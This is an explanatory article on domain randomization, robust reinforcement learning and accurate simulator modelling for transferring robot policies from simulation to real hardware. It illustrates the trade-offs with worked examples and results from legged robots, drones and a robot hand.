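# Domain randomization and robust reinforcement learning: training one policy for many possible worlds

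## Training in a simulator and acting in a different world

Domain randomization and robust reinforcement learning are two families of methods for training an agent to act in a world that nobody can describe exactly in advance. Both aim for one learned behavior that works in many possible worlds, including the real one. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. This usually takes a very large number of attempts, so researchers run most of them in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen if, for instance, a robot pushed off with its left hind leg on a wet floor. The simulator's model of the world is never exactly right. To prepare the agent for this mismatch, domain randomization changes the simulator at random from one attempt to the next, while robust reinforcement learning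 trains the agent for the least favorable world in a chosen set.

### Why researchers train in simulation

Practice on real robots is slow and expensive. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) gives the example of RT-1, a robot-control model from Google, whose roughly 130,000 demonstration episodes took 17 months and 13 robots to collect. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk by running 8,192 simulated copies of it at once on a single consumer graphics card. The run covered 250 million time steps in about 11 minutes, including three minutes to compile the code. Episodes in that simulator last at most 1,000 steps, so the run contained at least about 250,000 of them. The comparison is loose, since a human demonstration carries more information than a simulated attempt at walking, but the simulation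 took far less time and equipment.

Training in a simulator saves money, but it also prevents damage and injuries. A robot that must learn to recover from slips has to slip many times, and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that a simulator can stage the same slip 1,000 times without damaging any hardware. It also explains that an engineer can restart a simulation from a saved state and replay it with a different friction, which no physical laboratory can do cheaply. The same reasoning applies to driving and healthcare, where mistakes during practice would hurt people. In Go or an Atari game, the agent plays in the same simulator it trained in, so it never has to act in a different world.

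### How the result fails outside

Simulators differ from the real world partly because of ordinary modeling errors, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes many of them. Motor torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under load. Simulators rarely model batteries, so a real robot can lack the torque for a fast movement that worked in simulation. Simulators also use simplified laws for contact between a foot and the floor, because the real physics takes too long to compute. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues) notes that if a simulator has too little friction, the motor commands learned there can be too weak to get the real robot moving.

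Learning then compounds the simulator's errors, since the algorithm keeps any behavior that scores well, including behavior that works only because of them. Simulated bodies may sink slightly into each other, numerical jitter may produce a push with no physical cause, or a foot may stick where it should slide. A long enough search will find a gait that exploits any of these errors. Muratore and colleagues credit Koos and colleagues (2010) with the hypothesis that the behaviors that score best in simulation often do so because of the physics that the simulator models worst.

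Small mistakes also compound. If a robot's foot slips, its body can tilt into a position that never came up in training, and its next action is then even worse. *Physical AI* cites a result from Ross and Bagnell that quantifies this problem for policies trained by copying an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, its extra loss over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple that extra loss.

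A policy can perform well in simulation and still fail on the real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained one policy without any randomization or noise. In a simulation that also had none, it survived about as often as their other policies and rode only slightly slower, at an average of 2.6 meters per second. On the real robot, policies trained this way caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. The researchers mention this only briefly and give no trial counts. Because they removed all the randomization and noise together, it is unclear which omission caused the failure.

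Naik and colleagues tested whether randomizing floor friction in simulation makes a walking policy more robust. They trained two policies, both with randomized joint masses, joint lengths and center of mass. For one policy they also varied the floor's friction coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0, and for the other they fixed it at 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet, the fixed-friction policy fell in three of ten trials and the randomized-friction policy in none. On carpet, the two performed similarly. The difference on vinyl is weak evidence, because if the policies were equally prone to falling, all three falls would still happen to the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. A second test from the same laboratory gave much clearer evidence that a policy can fail outside its training conditions. A policy trained without randomization, and only on flat ground, walked well on the flat part of an indoor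 lunar landscape but fell in nine of ten trials on the side of a slope.

### The gap, defined

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by six components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R, a number of steps H, and a starting state s_1. For a walking robot, the state might contain the positions and speeds of its joints and the tilt of its body, and the action might be the joint positions to aim for next. P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities.

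A policy, written π, is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Its return in a given world is the total reward it collects over an episode. Because chance plays a part, theorists work with the expected value:

V^π = E( R(s_1, a_1) + R(s_2, a_2) + … + R(s_H, a_H) )

Now let the world vary. A simulator has adjustable quantities such as friction, mass, motor delay or lighting. These are the simulator parameters, written together as ξ, and each setting of them turns the simulator into one particular MDP, one simulated world. V^π(ξ) is the return of policy π in world ξ, and V*(ξ) is the return of the best policy for that world. If "real" stands for the setting that reproduces the actual world, the sim-to-real gap of a policy is

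Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real)

Chen and colleagues use this definition, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) uses the same one with ξ in the notation. Nobody can measure the gap on a real robot, because nobody has the best possible policy to compare with. The gap is useful in proofs and in experiments where a second simulator stands in for the real world.

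The sim-to-real gap is easily confused with the "performance gap", which Aljalbout and colleagues define as the difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in reality. A robot that stands still in both places has a performance gap of zero but may have a very large sim-to-real gap.

The definition also assumes, as do both Chen and colleagues and Fickinger and colleagues, that some setting of the simulator matches the real world. If none does, tuning cannot make the simulator accurate. In an example from *Physical AI*, a simulator that leaves out the twisting of a cable is wrong at every value of ξ.

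### Four things to optimize

Suppose engineers cannot determine ξ exactly. They have a best guess ξ₀, which defines the nominal simulator, and a training range, which is the set of worlds they consider possible, perhaps with a probability distribution p over it. They still have to decide what a good policy is, and there are four main answers in the literature.

- Maximize V^π(ξ₀). The policy should be the best one for the nominal simulator, and its score elsewhere does not count.
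- Maximize E( V^π(ξ) ) with ξ drawn from p. The policy should have the highest return on average over the possible worlds.
- Maximize the minimum of V^π(ξ) over the training range. The policy should do as well as possible in whichever world suits it least.
- Minimize the maximum of V*(ξ) − V^π(ξ) over the training range. The difference inside is the regret: how far the policy falls short, in one world, of the best policy for that world. The largest shortfall should be as small as possible.

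The sim-to-real gap is the policy's regret in the real world. The fourth objective therefore sets an upper limit on the gap, as long as the real world lies in the training range. Maximizing average return also minimizes average regret, because the best achievable return V*(ξ) does not depend on which policy the engineers choose. Worst-case training sets a lower limit on return but does not control the gap.

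Apart from the first, these rules are older than robot learning. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trace them to the theory of decisions under ignorance in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Uniform randomization follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which weights possibilities equally when there is no ground for preferring one. Training for the worst case follows Wald's maximin rule, and training for the smallest maximum regret follows Savage's rule. Milnor (1951) had already studied such criteria axiomatically for the RAND Corporation in *Games Against Nature*, and they still conflict with one another.

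### Four walking policies on three floors

A small example with invented scores shows how sharply they conflict. Four policies walk on floors with low, normal and high friction. The nominal simulator has normal friction, and the average weights the three floors equally.

| Policy | Low friction | Normal friction | High friction | Mean | Minimum | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4.67 | 0 | 5 |
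| B | 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.67 | 3 | 3 |

The nominal objective depends only on the middle floor, so it selects A, which scores 10 there, against 8 for B, 5 for C and 7 for D. B has the highest average, (1 + 8 + 9) / 3 = 6, against 14/3 for A, 5 for C and 17/3 for D. The worst-case objective depends only on the lowest scores, which are 0 for A, 1 for B, 5 for C and 3 for D, so it selects C.

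A policy's regret on a floor is the best score on that floor minus the policy's own score. The best scores are 5 on low friction (from C), 10 on normal (from A) and 9 on high (from B). On low, normal and high friction, the regrets are 5, 0 and 5 for A; 4, 2 and 0 for B; 0, 5 and 4 for C; and 2, 3 and 2 for D. The largest regret is 5 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C and 3 for D, so minimax regret selects D, although D does not have the best score on any floor.

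The average objective's choice is sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the floors. If the low- and high-friction floors stay equally likely, it selects B until the probability of normal friction reaches 0.6, and above that it selects A, as the nominal objective does. The worst-case choice is sensitive to the edge of the training range, because without the low-friction floor the minimum scores become 4, 8, 5 and 7, and the choice changes from C to B.

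Minimax regret depends on which other policies are available. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015), a paper on decision theory, defines regret relative to a "menu" of options. Removing C from the table lowers the best score on the low-friction floor from 5 to 3. The maximum regrets are then 5 for A, 2 for B and 3 for D, so the choice moves from D to B, although nothing about B or D has changed. Whether that is a defect is disputed. In training, at least, the menu is every policy the network could represent, and nobody deliberately removes policies from it.

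The worst-case rule, maximin, also has a drawback, which Dennis and colleagues illustrate with two policies and two worlds. One policy scores 0 in both worlds, while the other scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the policy that scores 0, giving up 100 points in the first world to avoid losing one in the second.

### What advance knowledge of the floor would add

An agent that received the friction value beforehand could use C on the low-friction floor, A on the normal one and B on the high-friction one, and would average (5 + 10 + 9) / 3 = 8 points. The best fixed policy averages 6, so lacking this information lowers the average by 2 points.

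Decision analysts call this difference the expected value of perfect information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes it as what a decision maker can expect to lose by having to choose before learning which state the world is in. *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) computes it for a collection of MDPs as here, by averaging the best value attainable in each one and subtracting the value of the best single policy. In that paper's tests, the difference averaged 7.88 percent of the single policy's value. In the invented table it is 2 out of 6, or a third, so a generalist, a policy that must serve many worlds, gives up proportionally more in the table than it did on average in those tests.

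Each selection in the example matches an approach used in practice. People who would choose A think a wrong simulator should be made more accurate, so they measure the floor, correct ξ₀, and optimize for it as if it were exact. Domain randomization selects B. Robust MDPs select C, as does adversarial training, in which a second learner makes the simulated world as hard as it can. Regret-based methods such as PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced, select D.

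A fifth school questions whether the robot should walk the same way on every floor. A policy with memory can take a few steps, infer the friction from how its feet slide, and change its gait. Chen and colleagues note that the best policy for the average objective generally depends on its history. If testing the floor left the policy one point below the best score on each floor in the example, it would score 4, 9 and 8. Its mean of 7 and maximum regret of 1 would both be better than those of any fixed policy in the table, but its minimum of 4 would be lower than C's 5.

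## The case for modelling one world accurately

In the example of the four walking policies, knowing the floor's friction was worth 2 points on average, and the most direct way to gain those points is to measure the friction. One can then optimize the policy as if the estimate of ξ were exact. Control theorists call this strategy certainty equivalence and have studied it most fully for linear systems.

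Supporters of modelling one world accurately argue that leaving any parameter uncertain lowers a policy's performance in the real world, because the policy must also cope with worlds that never occur. They also argue that many of a simulator's errors are in its equations, and varying the parameters cannot fix those.

Randomization can lower performance, including on real robots. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged Laikago robot to trot. Its top speed was 0.9 meters per second when they randomized masses, inertias, motor gains and delays in training, and 1.1 when they did not. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found a similar tradeoff in simulated tests of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Controllers trained with randomization had steadier returns across altered worlds, but a lower average. Randomized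 training is supposed to maximize the average over the training worlds, but the test worlds were different. The tests changed one parameter at a time and left the others at their nominal values, so the average was probably lower because the test worlds were closer to the nominal simulator than the training worlds had been.

### Fitting the parameters

Engineers can measure some parameters directly. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured the pieces, and ran experiments to find the friction in the motors. Inertia is hard to measure, so they calculated it from each part's shape and mass, assuming uniform density. To measure the delay, they sent a motor a command lasting a single time step and timed how long the sensors took to report the movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds through the robot's microcontroller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds through the computer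 that ran the neural network.

Other parameters have to come from matching behavior. Engineers record real states s_t and actions a_t, replay the same actions in the simulator at many settings, and keep the setting whose predictions come closest:

ξ̂ = the ξ that minimizes the sum over t of ‖ s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t; ξ) ‖²

Here f is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The recorded motion limits the accuracy of the estimate, since a robot standing still provides no data about friction at speed. The lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) therefore recommend comparing simulated and measured responses over the motions and speeds the task requires.

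Fitting can also fail because no setting of the chosen parameters matches reality. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with a second simulator standing in for reality. They fitted the center of mass, the body mass and the motor-controller gains of a simulated humanoid, then replayed one-second stretches of motion. Fitting reduced the average error in the body's position only from 80.8 to 77.6 millimeters, while a learned correction, described below, reduced it to 37.9. This suggests that most of the difference between the simulators lay outside the fitted parameters. On the hardest motions, policies retrained with the fitted parameters tracked worse than policies that were not retrained, with errors of 165 against 148 millimeters in one test simulator and 186 against 175 in another.

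### Errors in the equations

The ideal motor model makes torque proportional to current (τ = K·I, with K constant), but a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. Randomizing K can't reproduce this, because every value of K gives a straight line. When Tan and colleagues used the ideal model for the Minitaur robot, controllers that worked in simulation left the real robot sinking onto its feet or unable to lift them. They replaced the straight line with several line segments that follow the real curve, and added the measured delays to the simulation.

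They then compared three groups of controllers: one trained in the original simulator, one trained there with random pushes, and one trained in the improved simulator with random pushes. For each group they trained 100 controllers and ran the best three on the robot three times each. All three groups did well in simulation. On the robot, the first two did poorly and the third performed about as well as it had in simulation. The random pushes could not make up for the bad motor model. (The comparison had no group with the improved simulator and no pushes, so it shows that the better model was necessary, and leaves open whether it was enough.)

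*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) showed the same thing entirely in simulation. With a policy trained on the ideal motor formula and 25 randomized parameters, the simulated robot sank toward the ground once the motor was made realistic. But the paper's own method, which adapts the policy to its new environment, succeeded without correcting the formula. These results are evidence against relying on one fixed, randomized policy, but weaker evidence that accurate modeling is the only solution.

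### Replacing the motor model with a learned one

The motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, are harder to model. In each of its 12 joints, a command passes through control software, a motor and a spring, with communication delays along the way, before it produces torque. An earlier hand-written model of this process had nearly 100 parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept ordinary physics for the rigid body and replaced only the motor model with a small neural network.

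The team took the masses and dimensions from the robot's design files and estimated how wrong these might be. To collect motor data, they had the robot move its feet in waves of varying size and frequency while they disturbed it by hand. Sampling the twelve identical joints 400 times a second yielded more than a million samples in under four minutes. The network took a joint's velocity and its distance from the commanded position, at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, and predicted the joint's torque. The short history stands in for quantities that no sensor measures, such as the internal state of the motor's controller. The team trained policies in this hybrid simulator and ran them on the robot without further training.

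The network's average error on held-out data was 0.74 newton meters, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor model, which assumes that the motor delivers any commanded torque instantly. Policies trained with the ideal model, or with a hand-written model that the team had spent more than a week tuning, could not take one step on the real robot without falling. With the network, ANYmal ran at 1.5 meters per second, 25 percent above its previous record, and righted itself from all nine fallen positions in the test. This is unusually clear evidence that the form of the motor model caused the difference, because the training procedure was otherwise identical.

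### Learning a correction from real runs

Engineers can study ANYmal's motors one joint at a time with torque sensors. Many robots have no such sensors, so engineers can observe only the motion of the whole body. Gao and colleagues handle this case by keeping the simulator and learning what to add to it.

They first train policies in simulation to imitate human movements, run them on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, and record the result with motion-capture cameras. Replaying the recorded actions in the simulator gives a different trajectory. A second network, the delta action model Δ, then learns to adjust each action so that the simulator reproduces what really happened:

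f(s_t, a_t + Δ(s_t, a_t)) ≈ s_{t+1}, the recorded next state

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for instance, Δ learns to shrink the leg commands, and the simulated robot then fails to jump, as the real one did. The team then freezes Δ and continues training the policy in the corrected simulator. They deploy the policy without Δ because the real robot already has the physics that Δ imitates in simulation.

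Data collection was the bottleneck. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded motions, but the motors overheated and two robots broke, so the team settled for 100 motions and corrected only the ankles. The correction reduced the average tracking error from 61.2 to 50.2 millimeters on a kick, and from 159 to 112 on a one-legged pose that was not in its training data. These results cover only two motions, and on hardware the team compared the correction only with the uncorrected policy. In simulation, they also tried retraining with random noise on the actions, a form of randomization. The error was 126 millimeters with the correction, while the best noise level gave 150 according to the paper's text and 173 according to a figure caption.

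The same idea had already worked with far less data on a drone, which has no ground contact. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a racing policy called Swift in simulation for 50 minutes, then recorded three real flights, about 50 seconds in total. They used these flights to measure the errors in the simulator's accelerations. During retraining, the simulator corrected each acceleration using the five most similar recorded moments. They did not randomize the drone's physics. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions (5 of 9, 4 of 7 and 6 of 9) and flew the fastest race by half a second.

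In a simulated comparison, a policy trained with domain randomization could not finish a lap once the physics or the sensor readings differed from those in training, while Swift finished in every setting. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, since Swift had data from the target conditions. The other methods completed more of the track when given the same model of sensor noise as Swift, but only Swift finished reliably.

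Swift is also not a pure case of modelling one world. Its policy trained with one version of the physics but many versions of the sensor errors, because the drone's estimate of its own position drifts differently on every flight. The team fitted a statistical model of this drift and trained the policy on random draws from it. They fitted the model to only one track, and they warn that a change in lighting could make the system fail.

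### Rebuilding real scenes

Policies that rely on a camera also need simulated images that resemble the real ones. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, soft-edged colored blobs, fitted to photographs, which a computer can draw from new viewpoints. On its own, this produces a still scene. *RL-GSBridge* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) ties the blobs to a surface model of each object and moves them in step with a physics simulator, so the image changes correctly when the robot's gripper pushes something.

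He and Xu report results for two such systems. SplatSim (Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) trains policies on such images and runs them on a real arm with no further training. The policies succeeded 86.25 percent of the time on average, against 97.5 percent for policies trained on real data. That is a good result for policies that never trained on a real image, but they failed more than five times as often. RialTo (Torne and colleagues, 2024) scans a real environment into a simulation with movable jointed objects, imports a few human demonstrations, and improves on them there by reinforcement learning. Across eight tasks, robustness rose by more than 67 percentage points over a policy that only imitated demonstrations. This mostly shows the value of practicing in simulation, because the baseline had no simulated practice.

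The newest work reduces the labor of modelling a particular site. *Splat2Act* (2026) adapts general-purpose robot policies to a particular scene and its objects, with no human input beyond capturing them. This weakens an old practical argument for randomization, that modelling every site where a robot will work takes too much effort. But it does so mainly for appearance, because a photograph shows the shape of a mug but not how heavy or slippery it is.

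### A robot that did not need randomization

If the simulator is good enough, randomization may add nothing. Xie and colleagues trained policies in simulation for the Laikago robot to trot and pace, without randomizing the physics, and the policies worked on the real robot. The trotting policy tolerated 10 kilograms of extra load and a 16-millisecond delay. The robot's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5 percent of the true value. Training without randomization had therefore already made the policy tolerant of errors larger than the simulator's.

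An earlier team had failed to transfer policies directly to the same model of robot. Xie and colleagues traced the failure to two design choices: the policies received no estimate of the body's velocity, and the motor controllers were stiff, pulling each joint hard toward its target. When they reproduced either choice, their own policies failed on the robot, with or without randomization. They conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. It clearly helped with only one parameter, delay. Training with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds raised the delay the policy could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds.

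The study covers one robot at modest speeds, with one policy per gait on hardware, and Xie and colleagues expect a larger gap for running and jumping. The result also does not carry over to every machine. The bicycle robot of Jenelten and colleagues fell immediately when it was trained without randomization or noise.

### Why the simulated score is too high

The main objection to certainty equivalence is that training tends to exploit a simulator's errors, as described earlier. A small invented example shows that this happens even if the simulator is unbiased.

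In reality, a steady gait scores 5 and a fragile gait scores 4. Each gait's simulated score is too high or too low by 1, independently and with equal probability, so it is right on average. The engineer picks whichever gait scores higher in simulation.

| Simulated score, steady | Simulated score, fragile | Chosen gait | Score in simulation | Score in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | steady | 6 | 5 |
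| 6 | 3 | steady | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | fragile | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | steady | 4 | 5 |

The chosen gait averages 5.25 in simulation and 4.75 in reality. The engineer therefore expects a score that no gait can reach in reality, and the robot performs worse than it would have with the best gait. Choosing the highest simulated score favors gaits that the simulator happens to overestimate. This effect grows with the number of candidates, and a neural network can represent an enormous number of gaits.

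Muratore and colleagues call the first part of this, the 0.25 points by which the simulated score exceeds the best achievable one, the simulation optimization bias. For n training worlds ξ_1, …, ξ_n drawn from a distribution p, it is

E( max over π of [V^π(ξ_1) + … + V^π(ξ_n)] / n ) − max over π of E( V^π(ξ) )

This bias is never negative, because the policy that is best for the sampled worlds scores at least as well on them as any policy fixed in advance, including the one that is best for p as a whole. The bias shrinks in expectation as n grows, which is an argument for randomization. If the engineer in the example averages over two simulators with independent errors and prefers the steady gait in a tie, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16.

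Every copy of a randomized simulator uses the same contact equations and motor formula, so errors in these are not independent across worlds. They do not average out, however many worlds the engineer samples, and a policy can exploit them in all the worlds at once. The linear motor model used to simulate Minitaur was an error of this sort.

The size of a simulator's errors also limits the damage they can do. If the simulator scores every policy to within ε of its real return, the policy that looks best in simulation has a sim-to-real gap of at most 2ε, because its own score may be too high by ε and the truly best policy's score too low by ε. But this bound holds only if the simulator is that accurate for every policy. Engineers fit a model to data from old behavior, and training then moves toward new behavior, where the fit may be worse. The error of Hwangbo and colleagues' motor network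 rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton meters on data from the policies trained with it, though it stayed far below the error of the ideal motor model, which rose to 5.74. Engineers can address this problem by recording the new policy, refitting the model and retraining. When Kaufmann and colleagues did this with Swift, further rounds changed very little, which suggests that one round had been enough for that drone and that track.

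### Identifying first, then randomizing the rest

In practice, few teams rely on a single estimate. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20 percent in ANYmal's inertial properties, so they trained on 30 versions of the robot with different masses, centers of mass and joint positions. Gao and colleagues used basic randomization in the first stage of ASAP. Randomization still narrowed the gap between simulation and reality in Tan and colleagues' improved simulator, and the physical robot stayed upright for the whole episode in all nine runs of the best group. Combining accurate modelling with randomization had become textbook advice by 2026. For tasks that need precision, Lee recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomizing over the remaining uncertainty.

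Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended system identification, to humanoids with ASAP and to whole scenes with SplatSim and *Splat2Act*. Researchers are also still improving motor models. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) refines them to make four-legged robots faster.

How much randomization is still needed after careful modelling depends on why a parameter is uncertain. Tan and colleagues varied Minitaur's mass by only 20 percent either way because they had weighed it, and its inertia by 50 percent because they had only estimated it. Better measurements could narrow both ranges. But the team varied the floor's friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25 because that is the typical range for the robot's rubber feet on various carpets. Measuring one carpet more carefully would not narrow that range for a robot that has to walk on all of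 them.

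## The case for training on the average over random simulators

Supporters of domain randomization think that training on many carpets helps even a robot that will only ever walk on one floor. If the simulator's details keep changing, a policy cannot score well by exploiting any one of them, so it has to rely on what stays the same.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, developed this idea well before deep learning. At the time, some researchers evolved robot controllers by testing a population of small neural networks, keeping the best, and recombining and altering them to make the next generation. One run could need hundreds of thousands of tests. Evolving obstacle avoidance on a real Khepera, a small wheeled robot, had taken another team 65 hours. Simulation was faster, but critics expected simulators for harder tasks to become too slow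 to run or too difficult to build. Jakobi answered that a simulator can be wrong about most things, as long as its errors change from one trial to the next.

### What a controller may rely on

Some interactions between the robot and its surroundings are essential to the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. Jakobi calls the ones that the programmer chooses to model the "base set". A simulation also has many "implementation aspects", which are details that have no basis in reality but that the program needs in order to run. Suppose the programmer knows only that a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulated sensor must still return a particular number, perhaps always 7. The range belongs to the base set, but the constant 7 is an implementation aspect. A controller that depends on that constant will probably fail on the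 robot.

According to Jakobi, a controller will transfer if it uses only the base set and tolerates the errors in how the simulator models it. The method for producing such controllers has three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a simulation around it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so widely that only a controller that ignores these aspects can score well reliably.
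3. Vary the base set slightly as well, enough to cover the simulator's likely errors but not so much that no controller can learn the task.

Each controller's score was its average over several trials. To see why this works, suppose a fragile controller scores 10 when some arbitrary detail has the right value and 0 otherwise, while a sound controller always scores 8. In a fixed simulator where the detail is right, the fragile controller scores higher. If the detail is right in a fraction q of trials, the fragile controller averages 10q, which is lower than the sound controller's score when q is below 0.8.

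The variation has to happen between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey added more sensor and motor noise than the real robot has, at the same level in every trial. Because the extra noise was always present, controllers evolved that relied on it as they would on any other dependable feature of the simulator, and they failed on the real robot.

### Two crude simulations that worked

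Jakobi first tested the method on a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn toward that side at the junction. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. After a set distance, the program moved the simulated robot into the middle of a second corridor, facing a wall. In the real maze, the first corridor opens behind the robot at that point, but the simulation had a solid wall there. The program therefore made the sensor readings from that wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in some and random in others. It also varied the corridors' dimensions, the starting angle and the drift of the wheels.

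Evolution took about four hours on a workstation and covered the equivalent of 17 months of real driving. The resulting controller turned the correct way in all 60 real trials. Twenty of those were in a corridor 11 centimeters wide, although the simulated corridors were all at least 13 centimeters wide.

The other test used a camera-carrying robot that hung from rails and had to approach a white triangle while avoiding a white square. An earlier team had evolved controllers for this task on the real machine in about 36 hours. Those controllers were right about 80 percent of the time under favorable lighting and failed completely under a set of flickering lamps. Jakobi made very few assumptions about light in his simulation. Pixels showing black wall had a brightness from 0 to 13, those showing a white shape had 14 or 15, and those showing floor or ceiling could have any value. The way brightness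 changed within those limits differed between simulated trials. Under the flickering lamps, the new controller succeeded in 195 of 200 trials.

These results are impressive for such simple simulators, but they do not isolate the effect of randomization. Jakobi did not report any controllers evolved in the same simulations without the variation. The camera robot's network design also changed, because the earlier team's design repeatedly failed to learn the task in the randomized simulation. That failure illustrates the limit in the third step, that randomization helps only if the learner can still learn the task despite the variation.

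### The modern algorithm

Modern domain randomization keeps the random trials and replaces evolution with gradient-based learning. The objective is the average return introduced earlier, E( V^π(ξ) ) with ξ drawn from p. If θ stands for the weights of the policy's neural network, a basic version runs as follows:

1. Draw settings ξ_1, …, ξ_n from p, one for each simulated copy of the robot.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each copy, without giving it the setting as an input, and record its observations, actions and rewards.
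3. For each copy i, estimate the gradient g_i, the direction of change in θ that would raise the return there fastest.
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α · (g_1 + … + g_n) / n, where α is a small step size.
5. Draw new settings and repeat until the average return stops rising.

The distribution p does not depend on the policy, so the average of the gradients is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average. One episode per world is enough, and there is no need to find the best policy for any single world. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm works without modification, because the draw of ξ is another random event at the start of an episode.

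### Randomizing what the robot sees and how it moves

*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes randomizing appearance from randomizing dynamics. A robot's actions should depend on mass and friction but not on the color of a wall, so the ideal policy ignores the wall's color.

This affects how much performance a policy must give up in individual simulators to do well on average. A single policy can be the best one for every wall color, so averaging over colors requires no compromise in principle, but averaging over hidden friction values usually does. In the earlier example of the four walking policies, B had the best average but was the best policy on only one of the three floors. Camera position and table height change the correct movement, but they also change the image, so a policy that interprets the image well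 can adjust to them.

Even randomizing appearance makes learning harder. Slaoui and colleagues trained agents to balance a simulated pole on a cart while the background color varied. The agents learned more slowly when the colors came from an eighth of the full range, and performed worse when they came from half of it. Their scores also differed widely between colors. In a car-racing game, training with the full range of colors failed altogether.

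Their alternative trains on one background and adds a penalty to the training objective:

λ · E ‖ f(s) − f(φ(s)) ‖²

Here f(s) is the network's internal representation of a frame s, φ(s) is the same frame in different colors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Agents trained this way did well across the colors in both games. When only appearance changes, penalizing sensitivity to color directly can be more efficient than averaging over colors. The penalty would be wrong for friction, because the robot should respond to differences in friction.

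### The first results with deep networks

Sadeghi and Levine were among the first to use randomized appearance with deep networks. They trained a policy in simulated 3D scenes with about 200 surface materials, most of them realistic, and it steered a real quadrotor through hallways and open spaces.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) describe that work as the closest to their own. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, they tested whether the method was precise enough for grasping. They trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using only synthetic images that were not meant to look realistic. Every surface received a random flat color, gradient or checkerboard. The lights, camera position and number of distracting objects also varied between images.

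On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the position estimates were off by about 1.5 centimeters on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters in simulation. A Fetch robot using these estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter. Ordinary planning software moved the arm, so the experiment tested vision trained with randomization, not a learned policy.

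Tobin and colleagues also measured which forms of variation mattered:

- With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 different textures.
- Without distracting objects in training, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters.
- Without camera randomization, the error for an object on its own rose from 1.3 to 2.0 centimeters.
- Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

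Peng and colleagues extended the method to dynamics in 2018. According to He and Xu's summary, Peng's team randomized mass, friction, damping and delay, and the resulting policy pushed objects on a real robot with no further training.

### OpenAI's robot hand

Later in 2018, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI combined randomized appearance and dynamics on a much harder problem. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, they trained a humanoid robot hand with 24 joints to turn a block to a requested orientation. As soon as the hand succeeded, it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or completed 50 rotations.

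They knew their simulator was wrong in ways that no setting could correct. For example, tendons move the real hand, but the simulator applied torque directly to the joints. They calibrated what they could and randomized around the calibrated values at the start of every episode. Masses varied from 0.5 to 1.5 times the calibrated value, friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times, and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times. They also added effects the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delays, small random pushes on the block, and brief losses of the position markers.

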